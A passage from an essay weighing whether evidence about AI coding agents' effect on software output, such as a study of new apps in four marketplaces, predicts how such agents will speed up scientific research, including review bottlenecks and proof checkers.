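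Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps during their first three months did not increase. A growing share of the apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

### Whether software stands for science

Research has similar stages. Someone has to choose a question, check the analysis and decide whether the result deserves follow-up. If agents speed up only the analysis, unchecked results will accumulate much as unreviewed code does. Experts already need a long time to sort through the reports Kosmos produces, so the weak-link model probably applies to much of data-driven science.

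Evidence from software may overstate the pace in other fields, because programmers can test their work within minutes, while a laboratory may need weeks. Software tests can also miss scientific errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes how a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields, because software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI.

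In other respects, extrapolating from software could lead us to underestimate the effect on science. An app must compete for users' limited attention, but a correct proof can be valuable even if only a few mathematicians need it. Proof checkers also automate some of the kind of review that slows programmers down. A count of releases gives each one equal weight, but research varies greatly in value. If agents raised the number of published papers by 30%, the benefit to science could be negligible or enormous, depending on whether the extra papers included an important discovery.
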